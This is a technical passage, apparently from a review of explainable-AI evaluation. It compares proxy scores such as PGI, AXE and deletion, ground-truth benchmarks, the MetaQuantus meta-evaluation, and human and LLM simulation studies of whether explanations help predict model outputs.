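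Rawal and colleagues extend their argument to PGI, where it is less exact because PGI uses only the order of the variables and makes no linear prediction. They support it with an experiment on credit and criminal justice data, using ten models modified with other researchers' methods to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models decide by sex or race on real records but respond to a harmless variable on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations name the harmless variable. Rawal and colleagues checked whether PGI and PGU give better scores to explanations that name sex or race. PGI failed for 3 of the 10 models and PGU for 7. For one credit model, the misleading explanation had a PGI of 0.148 and the correct one 0.032. Some of PGU's failures were close, such as 0.481 against 0.479. AXE, a score that Rawal and colleagues designed to use only real records, passed all ten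 checks.

The deception works on PGI and PGU because they run the model on the same kind of artificial records as LIME and SHAP do. The harmless variable determines the output on those records, so a high PGI for it is an accurate measurement there, but an auditor needs to know how the model treats real applicants.

### Searching for the best score

If a score measures the quality of an explanation, one could skip the explanation methods and search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah call this property of a score solvability. Some scores can be solved without a search. For example, a score might measure how well the order of the attributions matches the order of the drops in output when we remove each word alone. Occlusion uses these drops as its attributions, so it must get a perfect 1.000. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, LIME got 0.527.

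For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they searched for the ranking of words that maximises the difference between the two averages. The film-review sentences in their experiment averaged 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, too many to try. They therefore used beam search, which tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by every remaining word, and again keeps the best 100, repeating until every word has a rank.

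| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME. When it kept only one partial ranking at each step instead of 100, it took less than a tenth of LIME's time and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717.

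The search might have found orders that exploit quirks of the two scores. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah therefore tested the search's explanations on other scores. Removing words in the order it found changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words on average, the best result (LIME needed 28.1%). On the match with single-word drops, the search scored 0.438, behind occlusion and LIME. When Zhou and Shah added random errors to all the rankings, the search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but stayed the highest. On models trained to rely on planted words, the search did about as well as established methods.

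These results make crude exploitation of the scores unlikely, at least for this one sentiment model. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are good more generally, because most of the other scores are also computed by deleting words and observing the output. An explanation that benefits from the model's odd behaviour on sentences with missing words would do well on all of those scores.

Zhou and Shah conclude that a score and a definition of explanation are two forms of the same thing. A score defines the explanation as whichever one scores best, and any explanation method can be turned into a score, for example by measuring the distance from that method's own attribution. Solvability, meaning that a search can optimize the score directly, is not a flaw if the user wants exactly what the score measures. Someone who wants to know which order of removing words makes the prediction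 drop fastest should use the search, since LIME approximates that order less well.

A good score becomes misleading when researchers present it as evidence that an explanation is correct in some further sense. High accuracy on test data is informative because the model has no access to the labels. But an explanation method has access to the model and the input, which are all that is needed to compute comprehensiveness, so a high value may show only that someone optimised for it. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports that the recent method DiffIG steers its explanations with a program trained to predict the score its developers then test it on. Without this steering, DiffIG still achieved 96 to 99% of its best result, so the steering contributed little.

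### Recent comparisons of explanation methods

A method's rank on one dataset is often a poor guide to its rank on another. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP gave the better explanation for 60 to 80% of the images by most scores, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost all scores. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, scored LIME, SHAP and the removal of single variables on 32 datasets. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its variables seemed to influence the scores most, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well its explanations scored.

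The most detailed recent comparison is by Kavak and Wachinger, who tested 15 methods with nine scores on three image datasets and two networks. The table gives averages for some of the methods. Its last column shows how similar a method's heat map for the predicted class is to its map for another class chosen at random. A value near 1 means the map hardly depends on the class being explained.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Similarity between classes (low is good) |
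|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.620 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Integrated Gradients, one random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| Integrated Gradients, average of 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |
| Deconvolution (one network only) | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.003 | 0.9999 |

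The size of the gradient has the worst deletion score of all the methods that Kavak and Wachinger ran on both networks, but it beats Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on insertion. Deconvolution, an early method that traces a network's activity back to the pixels, does fairly well on deletion. But its maps are nearly identical for every class, so they can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Deconvolution's averages also come from only one of the two networks, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest. All the correlations are low. Even at the highest, 0.207, the attributions account for only about 4% of the variation in how much the output drops.

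Integrated Gradients, averaged over 16 random baselines, came first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two. Every pixel in these baselines has a random colour, and many such baselines average to a medium grey. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that the choice of baseline matters much more than the elaborate paths from baseline to image that other researchers have proposed. Their controlled comparisons support this, because using straight paths instead usually did not make the results worse.

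Part of the method's lead may come from its similarity to the deletion score. Kavak and Wachinger delete a pixel by replacing it with the average colour of the training images, which is typically close to grey. For a model that only adds up pixel values, averaging over the random baselines gives each pixel exactly the effect of replacing it with medium grey, while ordinary Integrated Gradients, with its black baseline, gives the effect of replacing it with black. The deletion score therefore measures almost the same effect as the winning method. This can't be the whole reason for the lead, because the method also produced the most class-specific maps and often put its highest value on the object in the picture, and neither of those scores involves replacing pixels. Repeating the deletion test with black would show how much of the lead depends on the similarity. Kavak and Wachinger defend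 the average colour as a common choice that avoids off-distribution artefacts, but Gevaert and colleagues warn that any constant colour can create them.

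## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

Deletion, infidelity and similar scores measure how a model responds to altered inputs, and an explanation can score well on them without being right in any other sense. For a more independent check, researchers construct cases in which they know which variables matter and test whether explanation methods find them.

Some researchers generate a whole dataset. They compute the label from a few chosen variables, add other variables that don't affect it, and train a model on the result. Others take real photographs or texts and add a cue that reveals the label, such as a watermark. Researchers can also explain a model that is simple enough to read, such as a linear regression, and treat its coefficients as the correct attribution. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence,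 tests based on special data assume that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reason. Much of the difficulty with these experiments comes from that assumption.

### The suppressor benchmark

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. Each image is the sum of a signal, a distractor and noise. The signal has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left, and its sign depends on the class. The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, and its strength varies at random, independently of the class. Because the signal and distractor overlap in the upper left, a good classifier uses the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it, much as the thermometer model used the second instrument to correct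 the first. The pixels in the upper right are therefore suppressor variables.

Wilming and colleagues treated the signal pixels as the correct explanation. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and computed more than a dozen kinds of explanation. Their main score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a larger attribution (ignoring sign) than a randomly chosen pixel outside the signal. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect explanation gives 1.

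When the signal was strongest and the classifiers made almost no mistakes, Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. SHAP did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the model gets. It even assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left, where only noise disturbs the signal.

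The "correct answer" in this benchmark is a fact about the data, namely which pixels are associated with the class, so a method can describe the classifier correctly and still score low. The classifiers did use the upper right corner, and the gradient of a linear model is exactly its list of weights. Pattern computes the covariance of each pixel with the model's output, which for data like these is nearly the same as the pixel's association with the class, so it was expected to score best. The benchmark measures how badly people would go wrong if they read an attribution as a list of pixels related to the class, and with LIME they would do little better than guessing.

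Wilming and colleagues noticed that for PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two of the methods related to Pattern, the heat map of a single image closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image itself. These methods therefore revealed very little about individual images, even though they scored best on them.

Later work has moved to non-linear problems. The XAI-TRIS benchmark has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains a shape made of four blocks, determined by the class, on a background of noise. Smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because it correlates background pixels with pixels inside the shape. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these images together with brain scans that contain artificial lesions. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing the correlations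 between pixels beforehand reduces the importance that explanations assign to suppressors. Both take the pixels of the shape as the correct answer, so they too evaluate explanations against the data.

### Planting a cue in real photographs and texts

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) wanted a test in which the correct answer about the model is known. They imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Most of its patients have cancer, so a model trained on its images and those of a general hospital could learn to use the stamp to predict cancer. But stamping every image with cancer would not make a good test, because a model could still use the tumour and ignore the stamp.

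They therefore weaken the original evidence first. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. They then add the cue according to the resulting label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species with labels randomised in this way. The cue was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue in part of the photograph. They computed five kinds of heat map for the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate, and measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the region where the cue could appear. They used the same region for images without the cue, because the absence of a watermark there may lead a network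 to answer "negative". Since the birds were now unrelated to the labels, they expected a share close to 100%.

No method reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. Its regions covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Its success depended strongly on the type of cue. The maps also revealed a watermark better when it was present than when its absence had decided the answer. The networks must have relied more on the cue as they became more accurate during training, but the share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. No method was reliable for faint cues, which people are least likely to spot for themselves.

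Some of the attribution outside the region may be correct, though. Suppose the cue is a patch brightened by 10 units. A patch with a brightness of 110 could be an altered patch in a photograph with a brightness of 100, or an unaltered patch in a photograph with a brightness of 110. The network can distinguish the two by comparing the patch with its surroundings, so the surroundings act as a suppressor. Requiring 100% of the attribution to fall inside the region is therefore too strict for brightness, and probably for hue and blurring as well. The requirement is fairer for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

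In an experiment on text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with more than 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. But its attention weights, which determine how much each word position contributes to the network's summary of a review, barely favored them. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, articles got an average of 10.3% of the attention.

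This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as attributions to words, but the weights may still show accurately which positions the network uses. An earlier layer of this network mixes information from neighbouring words into each position. Information about a "the" can therefore be present at the position of the next word, and attention to that position is then correct, even though the word there is irrelevant.

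Zhou and colleagues also tested networks that first select a rationale and then classify the review from the selected words alone. All but one of these networks selected the articles almost perfectly. When half of each review contained decoy articles unrelated to the label, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles but included some of the decoys. A reader would wrongly conclude that these decoys had influenced the output.

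### The blame problem

When an explanation misses a planted cue, either the explanation method overlooked it or the model never used it. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the blame problem. One of the paper's examples is a published dataset of points in a plane, grouped into clusters. The dataset's answer key lists horizontal position as irrelevant for one of the clusters, but a network trained on the data used it to separate that cluster from its neighbour. An explanation that reported this accurately would lose points when scored against the answer key.

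An explanation can also score higher than it should. If the answer key includes a variable that the network ignores, a method that selects that variable will still score well.

Zhou and colleagues found the problem in an earlier benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background of each photograph revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. Adebayo and colleagues treated the background as the only correct explanation because a model could classify the images from it alone. But Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data that was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. Randomising the labels is meant to prevent a model from learning to use other features, such as the animal.

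Some newer benchmarks are still vulnerable to it. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates datasets of 5,000 records with 20 variables and computes the correct attributions from the formula behind the labels. But the explanations it scores are of a trained network, which classified between 840 and 921 of 1,000 test records correctly, depending on the dataset. The paper scores only explanations of correct predictions. This excludes the cases where the network clearly departed from the formula, but the network may have used other variables to reach the correct predictions.

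For non-linear formulas, the benchmark also defines the correct attribution as gradient times input. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), this gives 2 and 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after scaling. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 1/2 each, so a program that computed them exactly would score below the maximum, while methods based on gradient times input have an advantage.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the blame problem by setting the weights of most of their networks by hand. Each of these networks isolates one behaviour, like a unit test in software engineering. In one, the value zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient times input always gives a variable an attribution of zero when its value is zero, whatever its effect. In another, one variable cancels the effect of a second, as when a patient's normal temperature means little because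 they have taken a drug that lowers fever. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an explanation method, and known answers are very useful for catching such errors.

Even a hand-built network doesn't determine what the attribution should be. Lee and colleagues provide correct attributions for their AND and OR networks, but not for logical formulas in general. For AND, measuring the effect of removing each input gives different attributions from Shapley values, so whoever writes the test has to choose among several candidates.

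### Coefficients as the correct answer

Akhavan Rahnama recommends simple, readable models as the best source of correct answers, because the answer comes from the model being explained. Several benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients as the correct answer. Rawal and colleagues object that this can make very different models look alike.

Suppose an explanation gives x₁ an importance of 0.6 and x₂ an importance of 0.2. Rank agreement is the share of variables that have the same position in the explanation's ranking and in the ranking by the model's coefficients. It is perfect if the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3. It is also perfect if they are 0.99 and 0.01, so that x₂ hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, so that both variables matter almost equally (if they have the same scale). Likewise, the explanations (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) both have perfect rank agreement with a model whose coefficients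 are 0.7 and 0.3.

This part of the objection applies only to measures that compare rankings, since a measure that compares the numbers themselves would tell these cases apart. But Akhavan Rahnama warns that which explanation scores best can depend on the measure chosen. The numerical example in the paper doesn't show this, because the same explanation scores best on all three measures when they are calculated correctly, but it is easy to construct one that does. Suppose the correct answer is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). The explanation (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) is very close to it but has the first two variables in the wrong order, while (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) has the right order but is far off. The second explanation therefore scores better on rank correlation, and the first scores better on ordinary distance.

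Rawal and colleagues' other, more serious complaint is that a linear model has the same coefficients for every input, so a benchmark that uses them rewards a method for explaining every output in the same way. The lender's model from earlier scored applicants as income minus twice their debt. By its coefficients, debt is the more important variable for everyone. But if an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, which is the average debt, income accounts for all of the difference between their score and the average applicant's. Akhavan Rahnama describes a partial remedy, which is to multiply each coefficient by the applicant's own value for that variable. This gives a different answer for each applicant, but it compares them with an applicant who has no income and no debt, and a user may want a different baseline.

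### Why failure counts for more than success

A single case can prove that an explanation method has a fault, as long as the designers are sure that the network used a certain cue and that the method is supposed to show such use. For example, if a network must have used a watermark and a heat map assigns the watermark no importance, nobody can rely on that method to reveal every watermark.

Success proves much less, because it applies only to the network tested. In the bird experiment, SHAP did better on watermarks than on other cues, even though the networks had the same architecture and the photographs came from the same collection. A developer who had tested only watermarks would have trusted SHAP too much on changes of hue. Akhavan Rahnama makes the same point about tests on simple, readable models.

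Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developer trains other models that are certain to use a known feature, then checks whether the planned method finds it. This can eliminate bad methods with little effort. A pass is more informative the more closely the test resembles the real case in its type of data, its architecture and how visible the feature is. But people often use explanations to look for features they haven't thought of, and developers can't deliberately train a test model to use one of those.

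### AXE, a score based on real records

It would therefore be useful to have a score that works on the real model and needs no planted answer. Rawal and colleagues propose one called AXE, which measures how well the variables named by an explanation predict the model's output. To calculate it for a dataset, we do the following for each record:

1. Take the n variables with the largest attributions, ignoring signs, and drop all the others.
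2. Find the k records that are most similar to this one on the remaining variables.
3. Predict the model's output for this record by a majority vote of its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

AXE is the share of correct predictions. Each record must be excluded from its own nearest neighbours, because otherwise nearly every explanation would get a perfect score when k = 1. Unlike PGI and PGU, AXE never runs the model on an altered input.

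For a single record, AXE can be the share of neighbours that agree with the model's output. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a network predicts that a patient has diabetes. With n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP's explanation scores 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour out of five, so such scores are too coarse to choose between explanations of one output. Averages over a dataset are more informative.

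The main evidence for AXE is the test on ten models that hide discrimination, which it passed every time and by large margins. Explanations that named sex or race had an AXE of at least 0.955, and those that named a decoy had at most 0.765. The test was also rather lenient towards PGI, because it compared the correct explanation only with decoys. For one of the models, which predicts reoffending from race and deceives LIME, the scores were as follows:

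| Variable named by the explanation | PGI | AXE |
|---|---|---|
| Race (correct) | 0.006 | 0.992 |
| Decoy | 0 | 0.739 |
| Any other variable | 0.067 | 0.534 |

PGI passed on this model because the correct explanation's score of 0.006 is more than 0, although explanations that named some other variable scored about ten times as high. If the correct explanation had to score higher than those as well, PGI would have failed on five models and tied on a sixth. AXE would still have passed on all ten.

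But the test was also well suited to AXE. Each model decided by one variable, and the decoys predicted its decisions much less well. AXE has a problem when a variable that the model ignores is nearly a copy of one that it uses. Rawal and colleagues didn't test this, but we can work it out from the algorithm. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose stated income is above 20 thousand and ignores the income on their tax return:

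| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income (used) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Income on tax return (ignored) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| Model's output | reject | reject | reject | approve | approve | approve |

With n = 1 and k = 1, an explanation that names stated income and one that names the tax return both have an AXE of 1, the highest possible score, because each applicant's nearest neighbour gets the same decision in both cases. But changing the tax return never changes the output, so its removal effect and its Shapley value with a fixed baseline are both zero, and the explanation that names it is wrong by either definition.

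Because of the same weakness, AXE could fail to detect discrimination. If a lender's model decides by race in a city where neighbourhood almost determines race, an explanation that names neighbourhood would have nearly as high an AXE as the correct one. A dishonest lender would therefore only need to choose a decoy more strongly correlated with race.

Lopsided outputs also inflate the score. If a model rejects 95 of 100 applicants, the neighbours will nearly always vote for rejection whichever variable we use to find them, so even an irrelevant variable gets about 0.95. An AXE value therefore means little until we compare it with the value for a randomly chosen variable.

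Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply AXE to models that make similar predictions. They want explanations to differ if two such models work differently inside, and to be the same if the models differ only on inputs unlike the data. As evidence, they reinterpret the earlier test. A discriminatory model and its disguised versions agree on real records, so they belong to one Rashomon set, and AXE favours the correct explanation for all the disguised versions.

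That supports the second requirement. AXE does badly on the first, as the lender example shows. A second model that approved applicants with more than 20 thousand on their tax return would make the same six decisions. AXE uses only the records and the model's outputs for them, so it would give every explanation the same score for both models, even though they use different variables. To tell the models apart, we would have to run them on an applicant whose two incomes lie on opposite sides of 20 thousand, and the data include no such applicant. AXE resists the tricks that fooled PGI because it never uses inputs from outside the data, but for the same reason it can't determine which of two closely related variables a model uses.

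### MetaQuantus, a test for the scores themselves

Hedström and colleagues wrote a program called MetaQuantus to run their two checks. A score should stay nearly the same after a minor change and differ clearly after a disruptive one, meaning one that alters the predicted class. The program changes either the input or the network's weights. For images, a minor change might add random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001 to the pixels, and a disruptive change might add random numbers between 0 and 1. The program then explains the output again, recalculates the score, and repeats the process several times.

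For each kind of change, MetaQuantus uses a statistical test to check whether the scores have shifted, and it also looks at rankings. After a minor change, the explanation methods should rank in the same order as before. After a disruptive change, each explanation should score lower than the original. The average of the four results lies between 0 and 1.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten scores on four image datasets. The table shows five of these scores on ImageNet. The two ranking results are averaged over changes to the input and to the weights. Weight randomisation measures how much an explanation changes when random weights replace the network's own. Maximum sensitivity measures how much it changes when the input changes slightly. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object.

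| Score | Overall result | Methods that keep their rank after a minor change | Explanations rated lower after a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Faithfulness correlation did worst. After changes too small to affect the prediction, its ranking of the three explanation methods in the ImageNet test was about as good as a random reordering, which leaves each method in its old place a third of the time. This may be partly because the score relies on randomly chosen sets of pixels. The pointing game has the opposite weakness, since its score barely changes when the explanation gets much worse. Hedström and colleagues suggest that if the object fills much of the picture, even a scattered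 heat map often has its highest value on the object. The pointing game also has only two possible results, hit or miss, so many explanations get the same result before and after the change, and MetaQuantus counts a tie as a failure.

No score came close to 1, but even an excellent one may fall well short of it. One of the four results that make up the score is the average p-value for minor changes. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a shift at least as large as the one observed. If a minor change moves the scores only at random, the p-values average about 0.5, so even an excellent overall score would be about 0.88.

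Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable score need not be valid. The test for disruptive changes can also penalise a correct score. The gradient of the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ is (2, 1), which predicts the effect of every change to the input exactly, so its infidelity is 0. If we scramble the weights and get −5x₁ + 3x₂, the gradient becomes (−5, 3), and its infidelity is again 0. The explanation describes the new model perfectly, even though that model may be useless. MetaQuantus requires the score to get worse, so it would count this as a failure. A low result on this test is therefore a good reason to distrust the pointing game, whose score should get worse when a heat map no longer points at the object, but a weaker reason to distrust a score meant to measure faithfulness to whatever model it is given.

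## Tests of whether an explanation helps to predict the model

AXE checks whether a nearest-neighbour program can predict a model's outputs from the variables named in an explanation. In a simulation test, people make the predictions instead. They study explanations of some of the model's outputs, then predict what it will output for new or altered inputs. Researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who saw the same material without explanations. This doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, because researchers score the predictions against the model's actual outputs.

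Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations into three levels in 2017, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unifying VXAI*. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the help of explanations. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. Most simulation tests are of this kind. A functionality-grounded evaluation uses a proxy score, such as comprehensiveness, instead of people. Tests with real users cost the most, and proxy scores cost the least.

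### Predicting models of text and tables

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the test with new inputs, the students first saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for the new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the test with altered inputs, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for a changed version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

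Several precautions kept the students from succeeding for the wrong reasons. Students never saw the explanation of an output they had to predict, because LIME displays a predicted probability, which gives the output away. Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, because otherwise a student could have done well just by judging the film reviews. Students had to answer every question, so a method that explained only a few easy cases had no advantage.

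The study compared LIME with four other explanation methods. Anchor gives a rule, and inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same output. The prototype method shows the known case that the network treats as most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips, and the composite combines the other four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with bold for p-values below 0.05. Its two halves group the same 2,166 responses differently.

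| Explanation | Text | Tables | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect on text. The two positive results are also uncertain. About one of the 20 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for the ten comparisons in its half of the table.

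Individual cases show what an explanation must contain to be useful. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights. An altered version of the sentence kept both words. Correct predictions that the output would stay positive rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6 after people saw LIME's or the prototype's explanation.

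In another sentence, "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" along with two other changes, and the output changed from positive to negative. Anchor had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive output, but that doesn't show what the output would be without the word. LIME's weights for the changed words were tiny. Only 7 of the 13 responses given after the explanations were correct.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The ratings didn't noticeably predict whether the student then answered correctly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated but had no clear benefit, so asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model.

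### Heat maps

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites an earlier study in which heat maps did not help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about pictures. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online. They objected that participants in Hase and Bansal's study always saw the explanations second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. In their own experiment, each person was in only one group.

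Each of the three tasks had about 240 usable participants in eight groups. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the network. The other six each saw heat maps from one attribution method. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times.

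The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues trained. The second distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which untrained people find hard. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives most groups' average accuracy over the three rounds. Grad-CAM computes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network, and occlusion covers parts of the image to see how the output changes.

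| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

An asterisk or bold type marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. The effect size η², the share of the variation in accuracy associated with the group, was 0.089 for huskies and wolves and 0.042 for leaves. The effect for foxes was not significant.

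Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image matters to the network, but not what about that part matters. In the husky pictures, knowing that the network uses the background is nearly enough to predict its output. But a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their width or their pointedness matters. Colin and colleagues also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but with only three tasks it is hard to separate the effect of similarity from everything else that makes the fox images difficult.

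They also found that a proxy score, the deletion score, did not predict these results. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to participants, and if anything slightly less useful. The comparison covers one proxy score and six methods, so the evidence for a negative relationship is weak. But a developer who had chosen a method by its deletion score would have had no reason to expect it to help users.

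### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) surveyed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing.

Only 22% of the papers included a study with people, and fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the relevant field. Rawal and colleagues cite the same survey for a figure of one in seven, which is too low. The share of papers that included a study with people stayed at around 20% over the years, while the share with some numerical evaluation rose slightly.

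A more recent count is far lower. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. They counted only 128 (0.7%) that tested explanations on people. But they checked only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", so they missed any study that the abstract described in other words.

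Reviews of narrower areas suggest that Suh and colleagues missed many user studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of heat maps in 52 publications. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true figure were ten times theirs, it would still be only 7%.

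There must be fewer simulation tests than either count, since both counts include every kind of study with people. In many of the 128 papers, participants only said whether they found something explainable, or chose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one. Thirteen papers left out the number of participants.

### Written explanations and their readers

A language model can explain its answers in words, and readers can use the explanation to predict its answers to related questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

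Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' comments help to explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but sometimes they misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

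Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model to make the predictions. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. The predicting models could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 0.405 on one set of yes/no questions, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Part of its gain may therefore come from declining less often. Its predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so its gain is a poor estimate of how much explanations would help people.

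The largest recent test with predicting models is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second real record that differed in at most two variables, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

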